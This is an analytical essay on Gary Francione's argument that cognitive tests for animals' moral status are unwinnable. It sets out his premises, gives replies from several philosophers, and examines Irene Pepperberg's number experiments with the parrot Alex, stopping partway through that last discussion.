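# Francione's argument that cognitive thresholds for moral status are set so that animals can never meet them

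## What Francione argues, and the theory behind it

Gary Francione is an American legal scholar and philosopher at Rutgers University. He developed the abolitionist theory of animal rights, which holds that people should stop using animals as resources, however kindly they treat them. In 1990 he and his colleague Anna Charlton started a project at Rutgers, which they ran for ten years, where students earned credit for working on real cases involving animals. In *Animals as Persons*, a short piece about his book of the same name, Francione (2010) wrote that watching the legal system as an insider had taught him that "animal welfare simply does not work."

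The dispute he joined is about moral status, meaning whether, and how much, a being counts for its own sake. For most of Western history, philosophers decided this by looking at the being's mind. In a 2021 essay for The Philosopher, Francione writes that Aristotle and Aquinas held that animals lack reason, Kant added that they lack self-awareness, and Descartes took them for machines with no awareness at all. Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832), the English philosopher who judged actions by the happiness they produce, asked instead whether animals can suffer, and he thought a grown horse or dog more rational than a month-old baby anyway. But he still used animals' lack of higher mental abilities to defend killing them for food, reasoning that because they cannot look far ahead, they are none the worse for being killed and eaten. Francione believes that both Bentham's concern for animal suffering and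 his defense of killing animals became part of modern opinion. His writing on animal minds mostly attacks the defense of killing.

### The game of special characteristics

Francione states the complaint about mental tests most fully in *Animals as Persons*, a 2008 collection of essays. The passage appears in full on Goodreads' *Animals as Persons Quotes*, a page where readers copy out passages. Francione describes a "game of special characteristics" that nonhumans "can never win". In his account, once people have established that parrots can understand and manipulate single-digit numbers, they ask for double-digit numbers. Once a chimpanzee has shown beyond doubt that she has an extensive vocabulary, they ask for "certain levels of syntactical skill", or command of the rules for combining words, before they will grant that her mind is like a human one. He finds it ironic that, whatever the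 ability, some animals will have more of it than some humans do, yet nobody would think it right to exploit those humans in the same way.

Francione makes two independent complaints. The first is that people raise the threshold whenever an animal reaches it. This is a claim about human behaviour, and it could be false, or true only of some people and some abilities. The second is that some humans fall below the threshold but keep their protection, which would be awkward for defenders of such tests even if nobody had ever moved a threshold. Francione writes throughout that "we" make these demands, and in that paragraph he names no scientist or philosopher who made them. The paragraph reads like a report of something that happened, though the double-digit numbers may be partly satire.

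In both examples, people want the animal to resemble them, and they ask for syntax because it would show that the chimpanzee's mind is like theirs. Francione calls the view behind this the similar-minds theory (he also says "approach" or "position"). On this view, an animal's moral status depends on its having humanlike mental abilities, so animals matter more the more their minds resemble human minds. He argues that both people who eat animals and people who campaign for them rely on it, the former when they say that a pig cannot reason and the latter when they argue that chimpanzees should be released because they are so much like us.

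### How the argument developed

Francione's argument predates his parrot example. He has credited an earlier book for a general audience, *Introduction to Animal Rights* (Francione 2000), with the argument that animals cannot win the "similarity" game. The book's appendix of twenty questions and answers already includes the comparison with humans. Some animals have the "special" characteristic to a greater degree than some people, and some people lack it entirely. The appendix is on Francione's website, The Abolitionist Approach, as *Excerpt from Introduction to Animal Rights*. According to *Slaughterhouse Jive*, a critical review of the book in The New Republic, Francione found the evidence about clever animals interesting but unnecessary, even irrelevant.

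In June 2005 Francione made the case in the magazine New Scientist. *Nuestra hipocresía* (Francione, 2005), the Spanish translation of that essay, uses the "similar minds" label and directs most of its criticism at researchers and advocates who think of themselves as progressive. An industry of cognitive ethologists, scientists who study animal minds, had grown up to measure how far animals resemble people, often by experimenting on them. Francione thought it odd that the results still surprised anyone a century and a half after Darwin, who held that human and animal minds differ in degree and not in kind. His main objection was that the approach begs the question by assuming that the abilities humans happen to have are the morally special ones, when an ability such as flight could just as well be chosen. He predicted that it would produce new hierarchies, with apes and dolphins moving into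 a preferred group while every other animal remained a thing. The closing lines mention a parrot that understands mathematics and a dog that recognises itself in a mirror, but only as examples of what moral status should not depend on. The detail of asking the parrot for harder sums is not in the 2005 essay but in the 2008 collection, though since that book gathers essays, the paragraph may be a little older than its date.

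In posts on his website between 2006 and 2013, Francione repeatedly argues that animals cannot win, but his reason changes. In The Abolitionist Approach's *The Great Ape Project* (2006), where he regrets having signed a 1993 declaration on behalf of apes, he argues that people have known for years how similar apes are to humans and still keep them in laboratories, zoos and circuses. The Abolitionist Approach's *A Note on Humanlike Intelligence and Moral Value* (2011) adds that no other animal is likely to show more humanlike intelligence than apes, so if apes have not won, no other animal will. Here everyone agrees that apes meet the threshold, yet their treatment does not change, which is different from raising the threshold. The argument is also open to a factual reply, since the fundraising letter that Francione criticises in the 2006 post mentions countries that had already banned or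 severely limited research on great apes.

In *Equality and Similarity to Humans*, a 2007 post on The Abolitionist Approach, Francione argues that animals will never count as having the characteristic "to the degree necessary" as long as people want to go on exploiting them. He concludes that laboratory work on animal abilities is a waste of advocates' time, because the problem is moral theory, not missing facts. Elsewhere in the 2008 collection he supports this claim about motive with history. Nineteenth-century racists used phrenology, the supposed science of reading character from the shape of the head, to declare that Jews and people of colour had different minds. On this view, even an identical mind will not protect anyone where others have "a reason and desire to discriminate". The example shows that people can invent a mental difference when they need one, but not that everyone who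 cites a mental difference has invented it. A defender of capacity-based criteria (rules that tie moral status to some ability beyond sentience) will want a separate argument for that second claim.

By 2012, in The Abolitionist Approach's *Only Sentience Matters*, Francione had combined "similar minds" and the unwinnable game into a single thesis. He also noticed there that the game leaves out chickens and dairy cows, which people use in enormous numbers. He was discussing an online psychology programme's list of seven "almost human" animals, which went beyond the species that advocates usually favour but included neither. A year later, The Abolitionist Approach's *Do Chimpanzees, Dolphins, and Elephants Matter More?* restated the New Scientist essay without the game and ended with the remark that a chicken matters morally as much as an elephant.

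The latest full version of the argument is in an essay for The Philosopher that draws on Francione's *Why Veganism Matters* (2020, or 2021 by his own dating). He again describes "a game that animals cannot win", but the ability at stake is now awareness of one's own future, and the problem is that the threshold is vague. If killing an animal harms it only when it is connected to its future self, the required connection could span seconds, hours or days, and Francione thinks any choice among them is arbitrary. He says people will never agree that animal minds resemble ours beyond both being conscious. The argument no longer depends on bad faith, because honest people could also fail to agree on a cut-off.

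Francione kept the same slogan for two decades but gave at least three explanations for it: people raise the requirement, people ignore the animal that meets it, and the requirement has no definite level. Each explanation needs its own evidence. Showing that people raise the requirement takes a case in which somebody set a standard, an animal met it, and people then raised the standard. The claim that the requirement is vague needs no historical evidence. Francione moves between the explanations with little warning, perhaps because they all lead him to the conclusion he has always held, that sentience is enough for moral status.

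### Sentience and the one right

In *Sentience*, Francione (2012) defines a sentient being as one who is subjectively aware and has interests, "a being who prefers, desires, or wants". Those interests need not resemble human ones. This definition requires more than the capacity to feel pain, because it includes wanting. That a sentient being has interests then follows almost automatically, and the harder task is to show that a particular animal prefers or wants anything.

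Francione holds that sentience is both necessary and sufficient for having interests. It is necessary because a rock or a plant has no mind that could want anything, so nothing anyone does to it can go against its wishes. He defends this boundary against claims of plant consciousness in The Abolitionist Approach's *The Real Reason For Interest in Plant Sentience Has Nothing to Do With Plants*, arguing that plants react to things without responding to them. He applies the rule just as strictly to humans, writing in the appendix of 2000 that a person who is irreversibly brain-dead has no interests left to protect and that a basic right for such a person "makes no sense". In his theory, being human is neither necessary nor sufficient for moral status.

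Francione's claim that sentience is sufficient is the more contested half of his theory. Nearly everyone accepts that a sentient animal has an interest in not suffering. Francione claims that it also has an interest in staying alive, because pain and pleasure evolved to steer animals away from what threatens their lives and towards what sustains them. An animal in a trap, for example, will gnaw off its own paw to survive. To deny such a being an interest in life is, in his words, "to say that conscious beings have no interest in remaining conscious". But explaining why evolution produced a capacity doesn't establish what the animal itself wants, and Bentham could reply that the trapped animal wants to be free of the trap. Francione's position is stronger on one point, though, because his opponents still have to explain why anticipating the distant future should be what makes death bad.

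Francione moves from interests to a right through the principle of equal consideration, which requires people to treat similar interests similarly unless they have a morally sound reason not to. Every human has an interest in not being somebody's property, and modern morality protects that interest regardless of mental ability. Ability can matter for other purposes, such as when a university hires the better historian, but it doesn't justify taking the worse historian's organs. Francione argues that if mental ability is irrelevant to this protection among humans, it is also irrelevant among animals, so every sentient being has the right not to be property, meaning the right not to be treated exclusively as a means to the ends of others. In *Animals--Property or Persons?*, Francione (2004) insists that this is the only right his theory requires.

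The right is narrow, but its effects would be very large. It would end farming, sport hunting, animal experiments, circuses, zoos and the breeding of pets. Francione lived with seven rescued dogs when he wrote the 2000 book, and he said in it that if only two dogs remained in the world, he would not want them to breed. The right does not give animals a vote, create a general duty to rescue gazelles from lions, or require a manslaughter charge for a reckless driver who hits a raccoon. It also allows someone to save a human before a dog from a burning house. Francione says humans have a better idea of what death means to another human and may use that as a tie-breaker, or they may flip a coin. But he rejects the idea that the human is a "higher" being.

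### Why property status defeats welfare law

Most countries already have laws against cruelty to animals. Francione's argument that animals also need the further right comes from property law and is the oldest part of his theory. In *Animals as Property*, Francione (1996) argued that animals would make no real gains, in theory or practice, until their legal classification moved closer to that of persons.

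He illustrates the point with a hamster that fell ill one night. An emergency vet quoted at least $50 for a visit and asked why he would spend that when a pet shop would sell him a new hamster for about $3. Francione paid, but it troubles him that the choice was his. An owner may value an animal far above its market price or hardly at all, and the law protects either decision as long as the animal gets minimal care.

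In his account, the same logic applies to the anti-cruelty statutes, which forbid "unnecessary" suffering. If courts asked whether the use of the animal was necessary, most uses would fail, since people can live well without meat or rodeos. But because the animal is property, courts accept the use as the owner's right and ask only whether the suffering was necessary to that use. The law ends up banning what Francione calls "unnecessary unnecessary suffering", which is little more than a ban on sadism. Judges look to the customs of the trade to decide what counts as humane, partly because anti-cruelty laws are mostly criminal laws and people must be able to know in advance what they forbid. Judges also assume that a rational owner will not damage his own goods for nothing. This is why slaughterhouses must stun large animals before hanging them up. A conscious cow thrashes about, injures workers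 and bruises the meat, so stunning saves money. Francione puts the number of land animals killed for food at about 80 billion a year.

The New Republic's reviewer accepted much of this description but disputed the diagnosis. The reviewer argued that anti-cruelty laws are weak partly because only public prosecutors can enforce them, and prosecutors have small budgets and other priorities. The reviewer suggested that existing law would have much more effect if private citizens could sue on behalf of animals, a remedy that leaves ownership in place. The reviewer also pointed out that some countries had already tightened their rules, and that Francione had not established that reform must fail. Francione later replied that even in Britain, Switzerland and Austria, which claim higher standards, "the difference is not great", but he gives no measurements to support this claim, and it needs them.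 The efficiency argument explains well why owners resist expensive protections. It is a stronger claim that a legislature could never impose them, and Francione himself allowed, in an article for the Animal Law Review, that rights theory does not necessarily prevent advocates from seeking gradual legal change.

### Which protection animals lack

Francione knows that if the law forbids cruelty and most people approve, then animals already count for something, and mental tests can't be keeping them out of morality altogether. The publisher's description of his 2000 book cites an Associated Press poll in which two-thirds of Americans agreed that an animal's right to live free of suffering should be as important as a person's. The philosopher David Benatar, commenting on Francione's later book, observed that people who think animals matter are "not a niche audience".

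Francione's argument involves three kinds of protection that are easy to confuse. A being has moral consideration when its interests count for its own sake, to whatever degree. Full moral status is the strong protection that humans usually have. It includes not being used merely as a resource and, in most people's view, much more, such as priority in a rescue and a murder charge for the killer. The right not to be property is the only part of full moral status that Francione claims for every sentient being. He sometimes describes it in grander terms, such as "full membership in the moral community" in the 2007 post, but he attaches only this one right to that membership.

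The tests therefore exclude animals from the right not to be property. Even people who have never heard of Bentham grant a hen moral consideration when they object to someone tormenting her, whether or not she can reason. They start to bring up reason, language and self-awareness when the question is whether they may kill and eat her. Francione uses the term "quasi-persons" for beings in this middle position, whose suffering is supposed to matter but whose lives are not.

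He then argues that the middle position is unstable. Since owners decide what the interests of their property are worth, a quasi-person is in practice a thing, and the consideration that people sincerely believe they give to animals amounts to almost nothing. In his view, any being that matters morally at all must be exempt from ownership. The chapter titles of the later book follow the same path, from conventional wisdom about quasi-persons to Francione's *Animals as Persons*, a chapter subtitled "a Matter of Sentience Alone", and then to "The Right Not to Be Property".

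Francione's opponents distinguish between whether an animal's interests count morally and whether it should be protected from use. People who think that a hen's pain counts, and that they may still keep her for eggs if she lives well, may be mistaken, but they contradict themselves only if Francione is right about property. The distinction also affects what can serve as evidence that thresholds are set so that animals can never meet them. A psychologist who doubts that a parrot can add is only disagreeing about parrots. The doubt becomes a raised threshold in Francione's sense when someone makes the parrot's protection from use depend on the answer.

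## The argument set out in premises

Francione's line about a game that animals can never win contains two arguments, which he seldom separates. The first is that people ask for more each time an animal meets a standard. The second is about what a mental difference can justify, and it would hold even if nobody had ever asked for more. In his 2012 post *Only Sentience Matters*, on The Abolitionist Approach, he numbers them separately, as two complaints about advocates who concentrate on apes, elephants and marine mammals.

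### Raised thresholds

Francione never lays out the argument about people's behaviour step by step. A fair reconstruction would be:

1. People defend the use of animals by pointing to a mental ability that animals lack.
2. When an animal turns out to have that ability, people require more of it or point to a different one.
3. No moral reason explains the change. Only the wish to go on using animals does.
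4. So no performance would ever be enough, and the ability was never what justified the use.

Peter Singer, whose book *Animal Liberation* (1975) did much to start the modern animal movement, also thought that people argue from missing abilities. According to *Some Animals Are More Equal than Others*, an early reply to him, he argued that philosophers had traditionally tried to justify human privilege by finding some property, such as rationality or language, that sets humans apart from every other species. But the legal scholar Richard Epstein opposes animal rights without relying on such a property. Famous Trials' *The Case AGAINST Recognizing Animals as "Persons" for Legal Purposes* quotes his argument that cognitive capacity was never the basis of human rights. People differ greatly in ability, and they have often treated a lack of it as a reason to give someone more protection. If Epstein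 is right, no laboratory finding about apes could have settled whether animals have rights, so there was no cognitive threshold to raise.

Francione agrees with some of this. In the piece on his 2008 book for the website Rorotoko, he says that many of us would think a severe mental disability gives us a greater obligation to the person who has it. Both men hold that human rights don't depend on intelligence, but they disagree about what those rights do depend on. The raised-threshold argument doesn't apply to someone who answers "being human", but that person has to explain why species should matter and faces the charge of speciesism (giving an interest less weight merely because of the species of the being that has it).

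Francione also claims that people ask for more once an animal succeeds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Status of Animals* lists abilities that people have proposed as distinctly human, among them developing family ties, expressing emotions, starting wars, having sex for pleasure, using language and thinking abstractly. None of them is uncontroversially unique to humans, but that doesn't show that anyone moved a threshold. Suppose one philosopher picks language and another picks self-awareness, and then an ape learns some signs. This challenges the first philosopher's criterion but not the second's. An onlooker might think that people had switched criteria, though neither philosopher has changed position. Francione's "we" obscures the fact that different people hold different criteria. His best answer is probably that the ape is no better off either way, because people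 will keep using apes as long as somebody has another criterion ready.

In *The Provocative Elitism of "Personhood" for Nonhuman Creatures*, the animal advocate Karen Davis (2014) repeats a story from the bird researcher Lesley Rogers about a scientist who seems to have changed the standard. After demonstrating complex cognition in pigeons, including self-awareness, the scientist insisted that "if a bird can do it, it cannot be complex behaviour". This is very close to what Francione describes, although the story is third-hand and the scientist was talking about behaviour, not about whether anyone may eat pigeons. The remark could also be innocent, because a test that a pigeon can pass may be easier than everybody assumed. But that reading holds only if apes and children who pass the same test also stop getting credit for it.

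The argument depends most on the claim that only self-interest explains the change, which is also the hardest claim to prove. Teachers set a harder exam when they find that students can pass the old one by memorising the answers, but they don't do it to make the students fail. Similarly, a philosopher might have a good reason for caring about some ability, find that the old test didn't measure it, and ask for a better test. One way to tell whether this has happened is to ask if the philosopher could have worked out the stricter requirement from the original reason before any animal had passed the old test. If so, the threshold hasn't changed and was only badly described before; otherwise, Francione's suspicion looks reasonable.

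In *Liberté, Égalité, Animalité* (2016), an article on how law compares humans with animals, Anne Peters writes that some animals may have cooperation, language or rationality in a more or less rudimentary form, but that none combines all three. Peters separates this factual point from the question of whether it should matter morally or legally. If someone else made the combination a criterion for moral status, Francione would ask why three abilities together should make the difference when none of them did alone, and whether anyone had thought so before the separate abilities were found in animals.

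Even if people have raised the requirement every time so far, it doesn't strictly follow that animals can never meet it. The record supports a prediction that people will raise it again, but that prediction could fail. Robert Jones's *Animal Cognition and Moral Status* describes a thought experiment by the philosopher Jeff McMahan, in which gene therapy gives a chimpanzee mental capacities comparable to those of a human person. According to the reasoning, this "Superchimp" would surely be entitled to the same moral status as a human person. Anyone who agrees has a threshold that an animal could meet, even if no living animal does. Francione is right about people who would still send Superchimp to a laboratory, because they never cared about the required ability in the first place. He might add that the thought experiment doesn't help real chimpanzees. That's true, but a high threshold wrongs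 them only if the threshold is flawed, and their failure to reach it doesn't show that it is.

### Intent, effect and motive

The claim that people set thresholds "so that" animals fail can mean that they choose the level in order to exclude animals, or only that the level excludes them. Davis gives an example in which the exclusion need not be intentional. Chimpanzees could learn American Sign Language because their hands are dexterous in roughly the way ours are. An animal with hooves, fins or paws couldn't make the signs however well it understood them, so a test in sign language would exclude it, though presumably nobody chose sign language for that purpose.

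If Francione means only that the thresholds have the effect of excluding animals, he is right, but he hasn't said much, because any requirement excludes somebody. If he means that people set the thresholds in order to exclude animals, he needs evidence of what particular people were trying to do, and he rarely offers any. He would do better to take a position in between, which is that self-interest shapes the criteria without anyone planning it. In his 2005 New Scientist essay, Francione writes that people rank recognising oneself in a mirror above flying because they say it is better, and that it is in their interest to say so. People keep the criteria that let them carry on as before and lose enthusiasm for the ones that would oblige them to change, so after a while the remaining criteria are the ones that animals fail.

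Davis says more bluntly that most people don't want the animals they eat to be intelligent, "therefore they aren't". People can also suspect animal lovers of believing what they want to believe about animals' minds. In the 1970s a bird rehabilitator told Davis that Davis's parrot, Tikhon, acted only on instinct, which implied that Davis saw intelligence in the bird because she loved her.

The writer Syl Ko takes a more radical view, which Jessica Eisen (2019) discusses in *Feminist Jurisprudence for Farmed Animals*. Ko thinks that advocates who try to prove that an oppressed group is rational enough are trusting the oppressors' own explanation of their behavior. If Ko is right, differences in ability never caused the treatment, and oppressors only needed a threshold to cite, however high or low it was. This fits Francione's remark that people concede how similar apes are to humans and keep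 them in cages anyway. It fits his parrot example less well, since people would have no reason to ask for double-digit numbers if the answer made no difference.

Even if people adopt a criterion for moral status from a bad motive, Francione can't conclude from this that the criterion is false. Rejecting a claim because of its origin is known as the genetic fallacy. A hen farmer has an interest in believing that hens lose nothing by dying, but the farmer might still be right. A criterion invented purely to protect the meat trade could also happen to be true.

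Francione can still reach a weaker but useful conclusion. Often the only support for a criterion is that it strikes people as important. Jones observes that many people believe more intelligent beings have greater moral status, but that most can say little when pressed on which capacities count, how much, and why those and not others. The source of the belief therefore matters a great deal. If language would seem morally special to anyone who benefited from thinking so, whether or not it was, then its seeming special is poor evidence that it is. The belief might be true, but the person who holds it needs another reason to rely on it.

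Francione's argument works only against people who offer no argument of their own. Bentham argued that animals don't look far ahead, and answering him requires showing that this is a bad reason, whether or not he ate meat.

### Thresholds that nobody moves

Some philosophers, such as the Kantian Christine Korsgaard, state their requirement in advance and keep to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Korsgaard holds that humans can step back from a desire and ask whether it is a reason to act, but other animals cannot. An animal, she writes, "is engaged in conscious activities, but it is not conscious of them." She concludes that only humans have to decide what to count as a reason, and that they do so by reference to some description of themselves that they can endorse.

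Korsgaard reached this requirement by thinking about what a reason is, and didn't add it after an ape had passed an easier one. She could be wrong about apes, and evidence that a chimpanzee questions its own desires would count against her. But as long as she doesn't change the requirement, the raised-threshold argument doesn't apply to her.

Francione can make two replies. One is that announcing a rule early doesn't make it fair. An employer who has always required staff to be six feet tall hasn't moved the requirement, but most women who apply will still want to know what height has to do with the job. The other concerns consistency. When people say that animals can't have rights because they can't understand or devise them, the appendix to Francione's 2000 book, on The Abolitionist Approach, answers that nobody asks this of humans. A person with a severe intellectual disability might not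 understand what a right is and still has rights. (This is a form of the argument from marginal cases, which compares animals with humans who lack the same ability.)

Korsgaard's own conclusions help him more than either reply. She sees a big difference between beings that can reflect on their reasons and beings that can't, but she thinks both are proper objects of moral concern. When people demand recognition from one another, she argues, much of what they want others to respect comes from their animal nature, such as the desire to avoid pain. Other animals have such desires too, so people have reason to value those desires in them as well. Her threshold is fixed and, in her view, only humans reach it, but she doesn't treat falling below it as a reason to ignore a being's interests.

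A criterion for moral status is arbitrary when nobody can say why it should be this one and not another. Critics sometimes call a high threshold arbitrary because humans chose it, but humans choose every moral criterion they argue about, including sentience. Jones says that anyone defending a set of abilities that gives full moral status to all humans and only to them would have to identify distinctively human abilities, show that every human has them, and explain why they are the morally relevant ones and why they are both necessary and sufficient. A defender who accepts that some humans lack full moral status doesn't have to show that every human has the abilities, but still has to explain why they are relevant.

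Vagueness about the exact level of the threshold is a smaller problem than Francione sometimes suggests. A voting age of eighteen is slightly arbitrary, and a few months either way would do as well, but there are good reasons to set a limit near there. His best answer is that a voting age is a rough check for the judgement that voting requires. Being eaten requires no judgement, so the same reason can't justify a cognitive threshold for moral status.

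### Flight and the irrelevance argument

That answer already belongs to Francione's other argument, which doesn't depend on anyone having moved anything:

1. Suppose that humans alone have some mental ability beyond sentience.
2. A difference between two beings justifies treating them differently only if it bears on the treatment in question.
3. This ability doesn't bear on whether people may use a sentient being purely as a resource.
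4. So a being's lack of the ability doesn't license using it that way.

Francione questions the moral relevance of the ability by comparing it with things that other animals do better. Even if only humans could recognise themselves in mirrors or use symbolic language, other animals can fly or breathe under water without assistance, and he asks what makes the human abilities morally better. In the Rorotoko piece he compares calculus with flying, and recognising yourself in a mirror with recognising your own scent on a bush. He also uses the comparison against his own side. In the 2006 post on the Great Ape Project, on The Abolitionist Approach, he supposes that chimpanzees think rationally as humans do and asks "So what?", since neither they nor we can fly. On this argument, their rationality wouldn't give them a higher moral status than rats.

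Francione calls the usual answer question-begging, meaning that it assumes what it should prove. Someone says that humans may use animals because humans can reason. Asked why reasoning matters, they say that it raises humans above animals. But the original question was whether humans stand above animals in a way that entitles them to use animals.

The comparison works against anyone who stops there, but it doesn't show that all abilities are equal. A follower of Kant can reply that flight has nothing to do with morality, while reasoning makes it possible to have duties. That difference is real, and seeing it doesn't require assuming human superiority. But although reason explains who can be guilty of a wrong, the Kantian needs a further argument to show that it also determines who can be wronged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the beings who can recognise a moral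 claim are not the same group as those who can suffer a moral wrong. Jones makes a similar point about wolves. It would be nonsense to hold a wolf responsible for killing cattle, but it doesn't follow that the wolf has no interests that people must respect.

Francione tests whether an ability is relevant by asking what it is being used to decide. A severe mental disability may leave a person unable to drive, which is a good reason to refuse them a licence but no reason to take their organs. He says the same of a dog. The example is persuasive for driving and organs, but less so if an ability helps to determine what a being stands to lose. Singer thinks that the mental powers of normal adult humans do affect what they stand to lose, because they anticipate more, remember in more detail and know more about what is happening to them. On the view that Francione attributes to Bentham and Singer,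 a cow doesn't care whether people kill and eat her, only about how they treat her and how they kill her. If that were true, her lack of plans would bear directly on whether killing her harms her. Francione denies that it is true, and he may be right, but the example of flying doesn't help to settle the question.

The irrelevance argument can hold even if the raised-threshold argument fails completely. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argued, against Darwin, that there is a deep break between human and animal minds. They claimed that animals fall far short of humans in handling higher-order relations systematically, as a system for manipulating symbols can. In their view, this gap appears in nearly every area of thought and runs deeper than language or culture alone can explain. Suppose they are right and nobody ever changes the requirement. The claim that thresholds are raised would then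 be false of this ability, but Francione could still ask why having it entitles anyone to eat a pig.

Francione doesn't always take advantage of this. In the 2005 essay he also says that mental characteristics found only in humans would be inconsistent with the theory of evolution. That is too strong, and his favourite comparison is evidence against it, since birds fly and humans don't, which is consistent with evolution. He would do better to leave the facts to psychologists, as he does later in the same essay, where he says that even an ability unique to humans could not justify exploiting other animals.

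The two arguments also support different remedies. If people keep raising a good threshold, the obvious remedy is to hold them to the original one and protect the animals that have met it, which is roughly what campaigners for great apes want. Francione wants people to stop testing animals for moral status altogether, and only the irrelevance argument supports that. The argument about raised thresholds does give the campaigners reason to worry that their opponents may raise the threshold again instead of protecting the animals that meet it.

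### Bryant, MacKinnon and Nussbaum on being "like us"

Like Francione, Taimie Bryant objects to the demand that animals resemble people. Her *Similarity or Difference as a Basis for Justice* (2007) examines the reasoning that a just society "treats like entities alike", so animals that share the characteristics people think define humans should have equivalent protection. *Second wave animal ethics and (global) animal law*, citing Bryant, notes that social justice movements have often succeeded by proving to the dominant group that the "other" is not so different. But Bryant asks whether animals must be like humans to have legal protection from them. The subtitle of her earlier article, *Animals Unmodified* (2006), pairs "Defining Animals" with "Defining Human Obligations to Animals", which suggests starting with what people may do rather than what animals are like.

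Bryant's later work shows how much of the "like us" reasoning Francione keeps. *What If Animals Are Moral Agents?* (2025) begins with a horse named Justice, who sued a former owner for the cost of his lifelong care after her neglect injured him. One standard reply to the objection that animals can't bear duties is that infants can't either, yet they have rights. Bryant describes this as a claim that justice requires treating like entities alike. Francione relies on the same principle when he asks people to treat similar interests similarly. In the 2006 post, he accepts one likeness to humans, sentience, as a reason to stop exploiting apes. Sentience is the only resemblance he requires. A critic who distrusts any appeal to resemblance would object even to that, while Francione would say that without sentience there is nobody to protect.

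Catharine MacKinnon, the American legal scholar who pioneered the legal claim for sexual harassment, approaches the problem as one of power. Lee Hall (2005), in *Interwoven Threads*, a response to MacKinnon's 2004 essay "Of Mice and Men", quotes her remark that men's debates about what makes them distinctively human "have long revolved around distinctions from women and animals". MacKinnon expects the "like us" approach to produce rights first for "a tiny elite" of animals, and Hall adds that favours for a few can come at the expense of the rest. Francione made the same prediction about apes and dolphins, but he mostly treats the problem as a mistake in moral theory that the right criterion would correct. MacKinnon is more interested in who gets to do the measuring. According to Vegan Place's *Revisiting MacKinnon’s “Of Mice and Men”*, she complains that people look for themselves in animals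 when they should ask "what they want from us, if anything other than to be let alone". Francione answers that we should leave wild animals alone. MacKinnon leaves the question open and adds that people still have to work out how to learn the answer, so she has a use for the study of animal minds that he doesn't.

Martha Nussbaum, an American philosopher, gives that study a larger role. In *Justice for Animals* (2023), she criticises what she calls the "So Like Us" approach. She told Jack McCordick in *Martha Nussbaum’s Case for Animal Rights* that the lawyer Steven Wise and his Nonhuman Rights Project developed it. Asterisk's *The Virtue of Wonder* describes this as her strongest disagreement with other animal advocates. In an earlier article, *Working with and for Animals*, she questions Wise's use of the word "autonomy". If it means criticising one's desires in the light of higher principles,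 that is a lot to claim for apes. If it only means choosing among alternatives, many other species do that too. This makes it hard to set a threshold that admits apes but excludes other animals, even if everyone involved acts in good faith.

*Nature, Toothless and Declawed*, in The New Atlantis, explains that Nussbaum also rejects the old view of nature as a ladder with humans at the top. For her, injustice centrally involves wrongfully blocking an animal's "significant striving", either deliberately or through negligence. Different animals strive for different things, so people have to learn what each kind is trying to do before they can tell whether they are wronging it. Francione thinks that once an animal is sentient, nothing else about its mind affects whether people may own it. He would forbid keeping a sheep for wool however well she lived. Under Nussbaum's definition, people would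 first have to know what the sheep is striving for and whether the farmer is stopping her.

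## Parrots and numbers, apes and syntax

Francione doesn't name the parrot that mastered single-digit numbers, but he almost certainly means Alex, an African grey who worked with the American researcher Irene Pepperberg for about thirty years, until he died in 2007. Alex's record is a good place to check Francione's account, because Pepperberg published the tests one by one, along with the doubts that prompted them. The account holds only if the people who asked more of Alex were deciding whether to protect him.

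### What Alex did with numbers

Alex learned English words by watching two people talk. One asked the other about an object and handed it over when the answer was right, and Alex could join in and compete for it. Once he could name objects, colours and materials, Pepperberg taught him number words out of order. She began with three and four, went on to two and five, and left six and one until last (Pepperberg, 2006, *Grey parrot numerical competence*). Teaching the words in order might have taught him that each meant one more than the word before, and she wanted to see whether he would work that out for himself.

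In the first tests, Alex saw two to six objects of one kind (keys, corks, clothes pegs, or pieces of wood or paper) and had to say how many there were. He was right 78.9% of the time, and in many of his mistakes he said "key" without a number. When the tray held two kinds of object and the tester asked about one of them, he was right on 70% of first tries. Children who have only practised on uniform sets usually give the total for both kinds instead.

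Anyone who works with a talking animal has to worry about giving it accidental cues. Clever Hans, a German horse, seemed to do sums in the early 1900s but was reading tiny movements in the people around him. Pepperberg gave Alex at most one number problem a day and mixed it in with unrelated tasks. The people who tested him had not trained him on numbers, and a second person who didn't know what was on the tray usually confirmed what he had said.

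Alex's early scores didn't show how he judged quantity. People can see that there are three of something without counting, which psychologists call subitizing, and perhaps a parrot can do the same with six. So Pepperberg mixed four groups together, such as blue wood, red wood, blue wool and red wool, and asked "How many blue wood?" People can't take in a number at a glance when they have to pick out objects by two features at once. Alex got 45 of 54 right and did no worse on large numbers than on small ones. Eight of his nine wrong answers were the right number for another group on the tray, so he may have misunderstood the question but judged the quantity correctly. Pepperberg didn't conclude that he counted as people do, since birds may be better than people at taking in numbers at a glance.

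Research on children raised another doubt. A child may say "three" when asked how many marbles there are, but fail to hand over three marbles on request. To test whether Alex understood the number words he produced, Pepperberg and a colleague showed him three sets jumbled together, for example two orange blocks, three blue and six green, and asked him for the colour of the six. With no training on this task, he was right at the first attempt on 58 of 66 trials (87.9%). Guessing among the three colours would have been right about a third of the time.

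During one of these trials the tray held sets of two, three and six, and Alex kept answering "five" when the tester asked for the colour of the three. There was no set of five. The tester finally asked him what colour five was, and he said "none". Alex had learned that word for another purpose, to report that two objects had nothing in common or didn't differ. Pepperberg then spread six questions about missing quantities through the remaining trials, and he answered five of them correctly.

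In *Inside Dr. Pepperberg's Lab*, a series of articles for a bird-food company, Pepperberg describes how the work on addition began. She made two clicks and asked a younger parrot, Griffin, how many he had heard, but he wouldn't answer. When she repeated the clicks, Alex interrupted with "four", and after another repetition he said "six". She then tested Alex properly, with nuts or jelly beans under two cups. The tester lifted each cup for two or three seconds, covered everything again and asked for the total. Alex got 41 of 48 right on first tries. He always called five plus nothing "six" after a short look, but he got it right when he had ten to fifteen seconds, which suggests that he was doing something like counting and needed the time.

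In eight trials with both cups empty, Alex never said "none". He stayed silent five times and said "one" three times. Pepperberg concluded that he had a concept something like zero, but not the one human adults have. Scientific American's *Alex the Parrot's Posthumous Paper Shows His Mathematical Genius* reports on his last experiments, in which he added pairs of written numerals with totals up to eight and summed the objects under three cups.

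The most demanding test involved the numbers seven and eight. In 2004 Pepperberg began working with Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke, psychologists who study how children learn numbers. In another instalment of *Inside Dr. Pepperberg's Lab*, she recalls that both doubted that animals understand numbers as children do and were eager to test the idea. Children take well over a year to learn what the first few number words mean. Then they realise that each word in the counting list means one more than the last, and after that they understand "five" and "six" without anyone teaching them. No ape that learned numerals had made this inference.

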